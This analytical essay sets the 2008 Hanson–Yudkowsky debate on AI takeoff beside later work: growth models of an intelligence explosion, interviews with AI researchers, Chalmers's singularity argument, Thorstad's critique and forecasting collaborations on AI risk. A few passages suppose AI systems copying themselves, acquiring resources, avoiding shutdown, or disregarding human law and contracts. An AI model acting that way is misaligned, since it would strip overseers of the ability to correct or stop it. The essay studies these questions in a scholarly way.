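Current models start from a rule that makes the dispute over Yudkowsky's dy/dt = F(y) more exact. Let A stand for AI capability, starting at 1, and choose the unit of time so that

dA/dt = A^b.

The exponent b determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Each number in the table is the time when A reaches the level at the top of that column.

| b | Solution | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
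|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | A = (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 2 | 3.66 | 62 |
| 1 | A = e^t | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 6.93 |
| 2 | A = 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

As with Yudkowsky's F, growth is exponential when b is 1, slower than exponential when b is below 1, and faster when b is above 1. When b is ½, each doubling of A takes about 41% longer than the one before. When b is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A goes to infinity at t = 1. A goes to infinity at a finite time for any b above 1, but when b is 1.1 this doesn't happen until t = 10.

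Ord explains where b comes from by using a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ measures how productive that labour is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero.

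The result changes if AIs do the research. Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI uses computing power. Twice the efficiency then allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same computers, so L rises in proportion to A, and

b = 1 + λ − β.

An explosion now requires λ to be greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, b is 1.2 and growth diverges. If β is 0.8 instead, b is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

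Hanson had objected that anyone can derive infinite growth by leaving out diminishing returns. These models include diminishing returns and can still produce an explosion. Whether they do depends on whether the returns to research (λ) exceed the rising difficulty of ideas (β), and the evidence on that is mixed. Whitfill and Wu report that Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed estimates from several fields in 2024 and found it possible, but not established, that λ exceeds β.

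The later authors took this approach from growth economics, which Hanson had recommended, rather than from Hanson himself. Ord also points to older work by computer scientists. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described AIs that keep chip progress going and think faster with each new chip. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008 with emulated engineers, except for the length of the first step. Hans Moravec had already extended it in 1999 and 2003, and showed that it works even if chip progress isn't exponential. A referee who knew this work could have suggested that Yudkowsky start from it.

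Yudkowsky admitted that his 2008 chip model made minds faster but not smarter. Ord makes the same point about recent models in which the variable A stands for efficiency. These models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but nobody has yet satisfactorily modelled its intelligence.

### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

The model described so far assumes that adding researchers is enough to speed up progress. Hanson had criticized Yudkowsky's chip example partly because it made progress depend only on how long researchers could think. In AI research, the most obvious other input is computing power for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu asked how easily labour can replace it.

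They described this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. Suppose both inputs count equally, and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing power. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is ½, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

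Whitfill and Wu assumed fixed hardware and AIs that can fully replace human researchers, and they derived the conditions under which better software alone would lead to an explosion. In Ord's notation, these are:

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below zero |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. If γ is ½, the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 no longer explodes when σ is 1. The last condition means that ideas become easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

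To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more computing each company used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that the company could easily replace one input with the other. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that a company uses about 28% more computing per employee when wages rise 10% relative to the price of computing.

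Whitfill and Wu's alternative model assumes that researchers have to test ideas on AI models close in size to the largest current ones. As those models grow, each useful experiment needs more computing power, so they counted possible experiments instead of raw computing power. Their estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

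| Data used | Basic model | Experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different method of pricing computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave similar results, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold, though too close to 1 to be distinguished from it. There are only 27 observations, and the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. The bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of possible experiments constant and puts training computing on both sides of the equation in the experiments model, which probably helps explain why that model fits the data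 so closely. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its estimate "could be badly wrong".

The study therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. It does show that someone would need to measure how far researchers can learn from small experiments instead of large ones, which companies could record directly. Whitfill and Wu came to the question through current arguments about AI research, and they thanked readers of an online forum for comments on an earlier version of their paper.

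Luuk makes a more general argument about experiments. In Luuk's simulation, an agent looks for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. A clever agent chooses the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, and otherwise both choose at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, the clever agent finds the next one faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

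The figure is 4.8 when a tenth are useful, and it can never be more than 9. Testing takes the same time for every agent. When Luuk made each test 100 times slower to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of about 9.

This bears on the later part of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI develops molecular factories. Anyone defending that part would have to explain how the AI could finish the necessary experiments quickly. But the ceiling of 9 comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence as a probability of choosing well, which can't exceed 100%. The agents in the simulation also can't design better experiments or learn more from each result, which is much of what clever scientists do. And Luuk accepts that tests can be very fast when the work is purely digital, as much AI research is.

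### How long each round takes

Ord's own contribution concerns time. The growth rule treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a better successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. With a rule like b = 2, capability in successive rounds is

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²,

which gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth. But if every round takes three months, A is still finite after any number of years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity at t = 1.

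Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the rounds take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and adding just 1 to A in each round is enough. If they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so A stays finite at every date, even with enormous gains in each round. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a new way to make chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed model may take seconds, but that alone probably can't sustain improvement for long.

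Ord expects any explosion to come in stages. Growth speeds up as AIs take over the work and shorten the loop, then settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought steady growth unlikely because it would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly. Steady growth arises more easily in Ord's account, because growth is exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor and the rounds have a minimum length.

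Ord calls generation time a neglected quantity, but Yudkowsky made a closely related point in a 2013 report, where he explained how delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor. Ord also compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction but doesn't cite the report.

The paper includes a warning about measurement that also applies to the 2013 report. Yudkowsky had used chess as an example of exponentially more computing power producing only linear gains. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether returns look constant or diminishing can therefore depend on the scale, which also makes Hanson's calculations with doublings of general ability hard to interpret.

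Ord's analysis is theoretical, and he gives no estimate of b or of how short a generation can become. He also shows that estimates might not settle much, because small differences near a threshold lead to completely different outcomes and measurements of AI capability are rough. Returns that look explosive over a few years may not stay explosive. He therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

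AI could speed up research enough to matter for locality without approaching infinity. Ord notes that if AIs made research ten times as fast, a company would make a decade of progress each year. A rival three months behind would then lack what used to be two and a half years of progress. Ord thinks this would make it more likely that one project wins everything. His argument supports Yudkowsky's concern even without a foom, though the rival could still catch up by copying, as Hanson expected.

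### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed people who might know how likely such a speed-up is. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules would follow.

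Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and computing power came up as a possible limit in 11. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Each group was suspicious of the other's incentives. Some academics said that raising the subject could hurt a career, and sceptics said that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

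The answers about secrecy bear on a dispute between Hanson and Carl Shulman in November 2008 over whether a leading project would sell its technology, as Hanson expected, or keep it for its own research. In 12 of the 2025 interviews, participants expected companies to hold back their best research systems to protect a competitive advantage. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, which closely resembles Shulman's reasoning. In ten interviews, participants expected financial pressure to push companies towards release, as Hanson had. A startup founder said the companies need to raise billions every year and show growing revenue.

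Overall, more participants agreed with Shulman. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems internal and a fifth expected public release. The study's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 out of 25. Field and colleagues cite neither Hanson nor Shulman, so they seem to have come to this question through current company practice.

The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, so these counts can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion loosely, telling participants that it results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". Under the growth rule, exponential growth is the case b = 1, which doesn't diverge. Participants who accepted the idea could have meant anything from steady doubling to a takeoff within days.

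### Whether AI can invent new methods

In 15 of the interviews, participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Yudkowsky had expected a particularly large jump once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. Hanson had asked for evidence that anyone would find a dense series of powerful insights.

A PhD student who took part in the study by Field and colleagues thought that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. This is close to Hanson's suggestion in 2008 that insights follow something like a power law. The student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce the rare important ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which those are. Two participants considered judging ideas the real bottleneck, since an AI can easily generate many of them. An AI that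 can't tell good ideas from bad has to run more experiments, which makes a shortage of computing power matter more.

The same student said it would count as real progress if an AI proposed a new approach to the later stages of training and showed that it worked on a large model. The student also expected AI to make the first stage of training much more efficient within a year or two. Whitfill and Wu mention a smaller result from 2025, when AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found better algorithms that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. It would take 69 such gains in a row to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve shows that an AI can contribute to AI development, but one small gain is little evidence about whether AIs could find the dense series of powerful insights Hanson had asked about.

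## How the exchange compares with formal review and other structured disagreements

Several times in the 2008 debate, Hanson or Yudkowsky did not give an answer that a journal editor could have demanded. But real editors and referees let many problems through, so it is fairer to compare the debate with peer review as it is actually practiced.

### How much referees catch

In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues published an experiment on reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They anonymized three papers on clinical trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they asked 607 reviewers to take part, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers, which each had 418 to 522 reviewers.

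Journals normally use more than one referee, which helps. If each referee finds a third of the major errors, and they miss different ones at random, three referees together find

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27,

or about 70%. Real referees probably notice the same obvious errors, so they would do worse than this. They also know the usual ways in which a clinical trial goes wrong, and nobody had such a checklist for arguments about self-improving AI.

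*The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites research finding that, despite review, 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were wrong as printed, and that inconsistent significance values affected the conclusions in one case out of eight. It also notes that reviewers who can assess every part of a manuscript are hard to recruit. Yudkowsky's argument drew on economics, evolution, chip design and AI, so an editor would have had much the same trouble finding a referee as Yudkowsky and Hanson did.

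Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about 170 of the 1,678 submissions independently. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of those papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

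The conference's 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, again with a tenth of the submissions, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each accepted about 23% of them. In half of the disagreements, the first committee accepted a paper that the second rejected. These papers made up 11.5% of the total, so a second round of review would have replaced about half of the papers the first committee accepted.

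Critics on the blog signed their names, unlike most referees, but this may not matter much to the quality of a review. In a 1999 trial at the *BMJ*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked a random half of the referees to let the authors know who they were. Their reviews were about as good as the anonymous ones. However, 35% of the referees asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. That would make it harder for a journal to find referees, but Hanson had volunteered.

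### Chalmers writes the argument down

The closest thing to a journal version of Yudkowsky's case is *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers noted that most discussion of the singularity had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He wanted to state the argument for it so clearly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Two of the people he thanked for comments, Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, had taken part in the 2008 exchange.

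Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument had three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

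Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build a successor, stops the machines or their makers from using their abilities.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, it can design systems at least 10% more intelligent than those the other can design. With a gain of 10% in every generation, intelligence grows 100-fold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious obstacle in the structure of the argument.

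He gave some reasons to think they wouldn't occur too soon. A small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone designs. Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. An intelligent designer can also jump to a distant, better design without passing through the designs in between, as Yudkowsky had argued. The Turing example is weak support because Turing worked with other people's mathematics and equipment, much as Engelbart's team did. The computer was also far less intelligent than Turing, so the example doesn't show a designer producing a more intelligent one.

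Chalmers was more successful with a problem that had troubled the blog exchange, where nobody could say what a doubling of general ability meant. He showed that the argument can be stated in terms of specific capacities, without a single measure of intelligence. The first is a capacity G, such as programming ability, that lets a system with more of it build others with proportionately more still. The second is a capacity we care about, H, that rises when G becomes large enough. A critic can then ask separately whether systems that program better can build proportionately better programmers, and whether better programming leads to better science.

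But Chalmers had made the claim easier to defend. His premises allow decades where Yudkowsky expected weeks, and they don't require one project to leave the others behind. All three could still be true if the whole world economy took off together, as Hanson expected. Chalmers therefore carefully defended something Hanson had largely accepted in 2008, and didn't address locality, which Hanson had not accepted.

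### What the commentators did with it

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to Chalmers's argument and published 26 over two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that fully endorsed the idea of a singularity, eleven or so that leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. He thought only three of the seven had dealt with his argument in detail.

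One of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already required every step to be at least a certain size, so McDermott should have attacked the premise that such steps would keep coming. That is correct, but it only moves the objection to a different premise. Chalmers thought the outcome might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

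On the blog, Hanson had attacked the same assumption repeatedly in less than five weeks, using evidence from economic growth, Engelbart's laboratory and the small number of deep insights in AI. He was looking for the weakest point in a position he rejected, whereas the commentators could write about whatever interested them, and several chose consciousness or personal identity. Neither an invitation to comment nor a comment section makes anyone responsible for testing the central premise.

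One of the best responses Chalmers heard came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who pointed out that the argument also seems to work for education. A "superteacher" could teach others to be even better teachers, who could do the same, so there ought to be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested that the proportionality thesis probably fails here, because being 10% better at teaching doesn't mean you can make your pupils 10% better at it, and the capacity of the human brain sets limits. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI should be able to explain why designing minds is different from teaching.

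Hanson was among the mildly sceptical commentators, but his complaint was almost the opposite of the one he had made to Yudkowsky. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he agreed that mental capacities would grow enormously within centuries and said this followed simply from extending historical trends. Average IQ scores, for example, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that even three centuries of this would add only 90 points, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers had the stronger argument here, although Hanson was mainly thinking of what whole civilizations, rather than individuals, can do.

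### The same objection in both places

Hanson also repeated an argument from 2008, that people and machines can live together peacefully if they share institutions such as law and property. He recounts in *Chalmers Reply #2* that he first put this to Chalmers on his blog in April 2010 and later wrote a 3,000-word comment for the journal. He therefore made much the same objection on a blog and in a journal.

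In the journal version, Hanson compared the arrival of superintelligent machines to that of a younger generation. Older people save for retirement and rely on the young to honour their claims, and they could also use their wills to pay the young to keep some of the old loyalties. If courts had enforced such contracts for long enough, he argued, later generations wouldn't dare to break them, because people might stop honouring other contracts too.

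Chalmers ended the published exchange with a one-paragraph reply. He argued that humans might have too little to offer vastly more powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones, and concluded that even Hanson's approach would require machines with suitable values. These are good objections, but Chalmers didn't discuss the unravelling of contracts, which was Hanson's reason for expecting the machines to behave.

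The argument had gone several rounds further on the blog, where Shulman had raised both of Chalmers's points in another form and Hanson had answered him. Hanson didn't win that argument, but readers could see his reply. Chalmers's version is easier to find and takes a minute to read.

A reader of Hanson's post on the journal comment pointed out that nobody owns the air, a problem neither man had discussed in print. If 100 trillion AIs voted to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, they could make the planet uninhabitable for ten billion humans without breaking any contract. The reader imagined the AIs giving oxygen to everyone already alive and charging newcomers the market rate. Contracts protect only what people already have a legal claim to, so Hanson's proposal would need to cover many things, such as air, that nobody has ever had to buy.

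### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the assumption that Chalmers had wanted the commentators to examine. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the claim that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond us. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI might approach the human level.

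He begins with the burden of proof. Many things grow very fast for a while and then slow down. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it was a little over eight billion that year. Anyone who predicts that fast growth will continue through many orders of magnitude therefore needs unusually good evidence. Hanson had reasoned similarly in 2008.

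Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Thorstad also cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the same amount of research on computer chips produced only an eighteenth as much progress in 2014 as in 1971. The industry kept Moore's Law going by spending vastly more.

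The last figure would have been very useful in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about chip engineers without any measurements. It confirms that the work was getting much harder. But it doesn't follow that emulated engineers running on their own chips would have slowed down. If chips doubled in power every two years, they became about three million times better over those 43 years, while the work became 18 times harder. In the growth model that Ord uses, with no duplicated work (λ = 1), the exponent for rising difficulty is

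β = ln 18 / ln 3,000,000 ≈ 0.19.

Growth in that model explodes whenever λ is greater than β, so it would have exploded here by a wide margin.

This assumes that chip research needs only thinking time. Thorstad argues separately against that, because an algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows and new hardware takes time to build. He also thinks even slowly diminishing returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. They would, but so would increases in the researchers' speed, and the chip figures suggest that speed could easily grow faster. His case therefore has to depend more on bottlenecks than on diminishing returns.

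A forum *Summary* of the paper describes Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, who had written that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more powerful. Bostrom relied on the past pace of progress in hardware and software, which he took to mean a doubling of ability every 18 months. Thorstad answers that fifty years of exponentially better hardware have brought much slower gains in intelligence. As with chess ratings, the answer depends on how one measures intelligence.

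Thorstad had published an earlier version as a working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so readers can compare the two:

| Working paper, 2022 | Journal version, 2024 |
|---|---|
| The growth assumptions are "implausible" | They are "undersupported" |
| The case for the hypothesis is "surprisingly thin" | The balance of evidence is against it |
| It deserves "very low credence" until better evidence appears | It deserves "low credence" |
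| Its falsity should be uncontroversial | The same, "though others may disagree" |

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) in effect argued that the hypothesis was false. The journal version still leans that way, but mainly argues that the hypothesis's defenders haven't done enough to support it, which a referee can check by reading their defences. The journal doesn't publish its referees' reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the referees asked for these changes or Thorstad had second thoughts.

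Other philosophers have begun to respond. In its abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still change AI models' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

### Agreeing on a test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was frustrated by debates in which both sides quoted the evidence they liked, and he promoted an alternative called adversarial collaboration. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the steps. Opponents work out exactly where they disagree and agree in advance on what evidence would settle the matter. They then work together to collect that evidence and publish the result under both their names, whoever turns out to be right.

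*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most had found the work harder than ordinary research, largely because they had to agree on every choice of method. But they reported few serious conflicts and mostly thought the results were better than those of their other work. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but become a little more open-minded. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

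These results probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part in the study. The method also needs a testable question. Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't have run an experiment on foom, but they might have tested some of the claims behind it. For instance, they could have agreed on what each possible answer would mean, then asked a chip company how much its engineers slowed down when a computer upgrade arrived late.

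A project run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, came much closer to the subject of the 2008 debate. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried group was made up of AI safety researchers and others who had studied the subject. Many of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

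Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when a forum discussion turned hostile. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

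| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the small shift in the worried group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six members lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

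The participants and organizers also came up with about 250 candidates for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical worried participant's only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

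It's hard to do much better, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a certain question will resolve as yes. If a yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, then a no has to raise it to 29.7%, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The answer can change this person's view a lot, but the expected change, averaged over the possible answers, is zero. Two people expect their views to end up closer only if they disagree about which answer is likely or what it would mean.

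The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than their other estimates suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median estimate was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

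The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of reasoning, while the worried group began with what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. This closely resembles the difference between Hanson's outside view and Yudkowsky's reasoning from causes. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggested that the difference might not be a matter of taste, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain what will cause it, and that takes a longer argument than saying no such break has ever happened.

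This result weakens the case for blaming procedure for Hanson and Yudkowsky's failure to agree. They had no moderator, didn't systematically summarize each other's views and ran out of time. But the participants in 2023 had all the help that the earlier debate lacked, and they hardly moved either. Better procedures might have made the 2008 exchange clearer and shorter, but there is little reason to think they would have ended the disagreement.

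At least one forecast from an earlier tournament by the same institute can now be checked. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. One question can't show which group is right about catastrophe, but a record of many such questions would give outsiders a better basis than credentials for judging the two groups. The project itself has since passed ordinary peer review and was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

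### Function by function

The blog did worse than formal review on screening, since it had none. It is less clear how much readers lost as a result. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that reviewers can reliably turn away weak papers but choose among the rest partly by luck. A journal would surely have returned Yudkowsky's unfinished case in November 2008. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, so a journal might also have rejected the finished case because of its subject.

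The blog found errors about as well as formal review does, and probably better on the largest questions. Hanson found the main gaps in the argument and kept returning to them, while 26 invited commentators mostly passed over Chalmers's central premise. The blog did worse on details. Nobody seems to have corrected Yudkowsky's arithmetic about the coin, or Shulman's claim that extra hardware would turn steady growth into an explosion. Schroter's results suggest that referees might have missed these errors too, and nobody knows how many errors the debate contained.

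Formal review was better at forcing revision. Before publication, referees can hold up a paper until the author responds, but Yudkowsky was free to weaken his claim about speed and leave his main statement as it was. He did rebuild the argument in 2013, but by choice and after more than four years. The journal commentaries on Chalmers had no more power to force changes than a blog post, because they appeared after his article, and he answered them without having to revise it.

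Acceptance by a journal or conference gives outsiders some sign that a competent person has checked an argument, though the disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees showed that this signal is noisy. The blog offered no such sign, and this affected which version of the argument later scholars answered. Thorstad directs his detailed replies at Chalmers and Bostrom. He cites a 2013 work by Yudkowsky in his introduction, but to show what the Singularity Institute was studying.

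The blog left a better public record than ordinary journal review, which keeps its reports private, and about as good a record as the published commentaries on Chalmers. Readers can still miss a criticism that appears in print. A 2013 academic anthology included a short response by Hanson at the end of an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A reader who kept linking to the response found that people didn't realize they had to scroll down to see it, and so copied it all into a forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*.

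### What speaks for each

Open debate is most useful while an idea is too new to have experts. An editor in 2008 would have had to guess who was qualified to judge foom, but people who knew about chips or chess could join the discussion on the blog. Critics could also press a point for as long as it interested them, at almost no expense. Chalmers's article depended on this kind of discussion. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and by the time he wrote about it, people outside universities had been arguing over the idea for years.

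The strongest argument for formal publication is that it requires the author to finish the argument. Chalmers had to put his case in one place, define his terms and say which premise the rest depended on. This helped even though his commentators largely ignored that premise, because more than ten years later Thorstad could go straight to the growth assumptions. To do the same with the blog exchange, a philosopher would first have had to piece the argument together from dozens of posts, as Kaj Sotala did in 2012.
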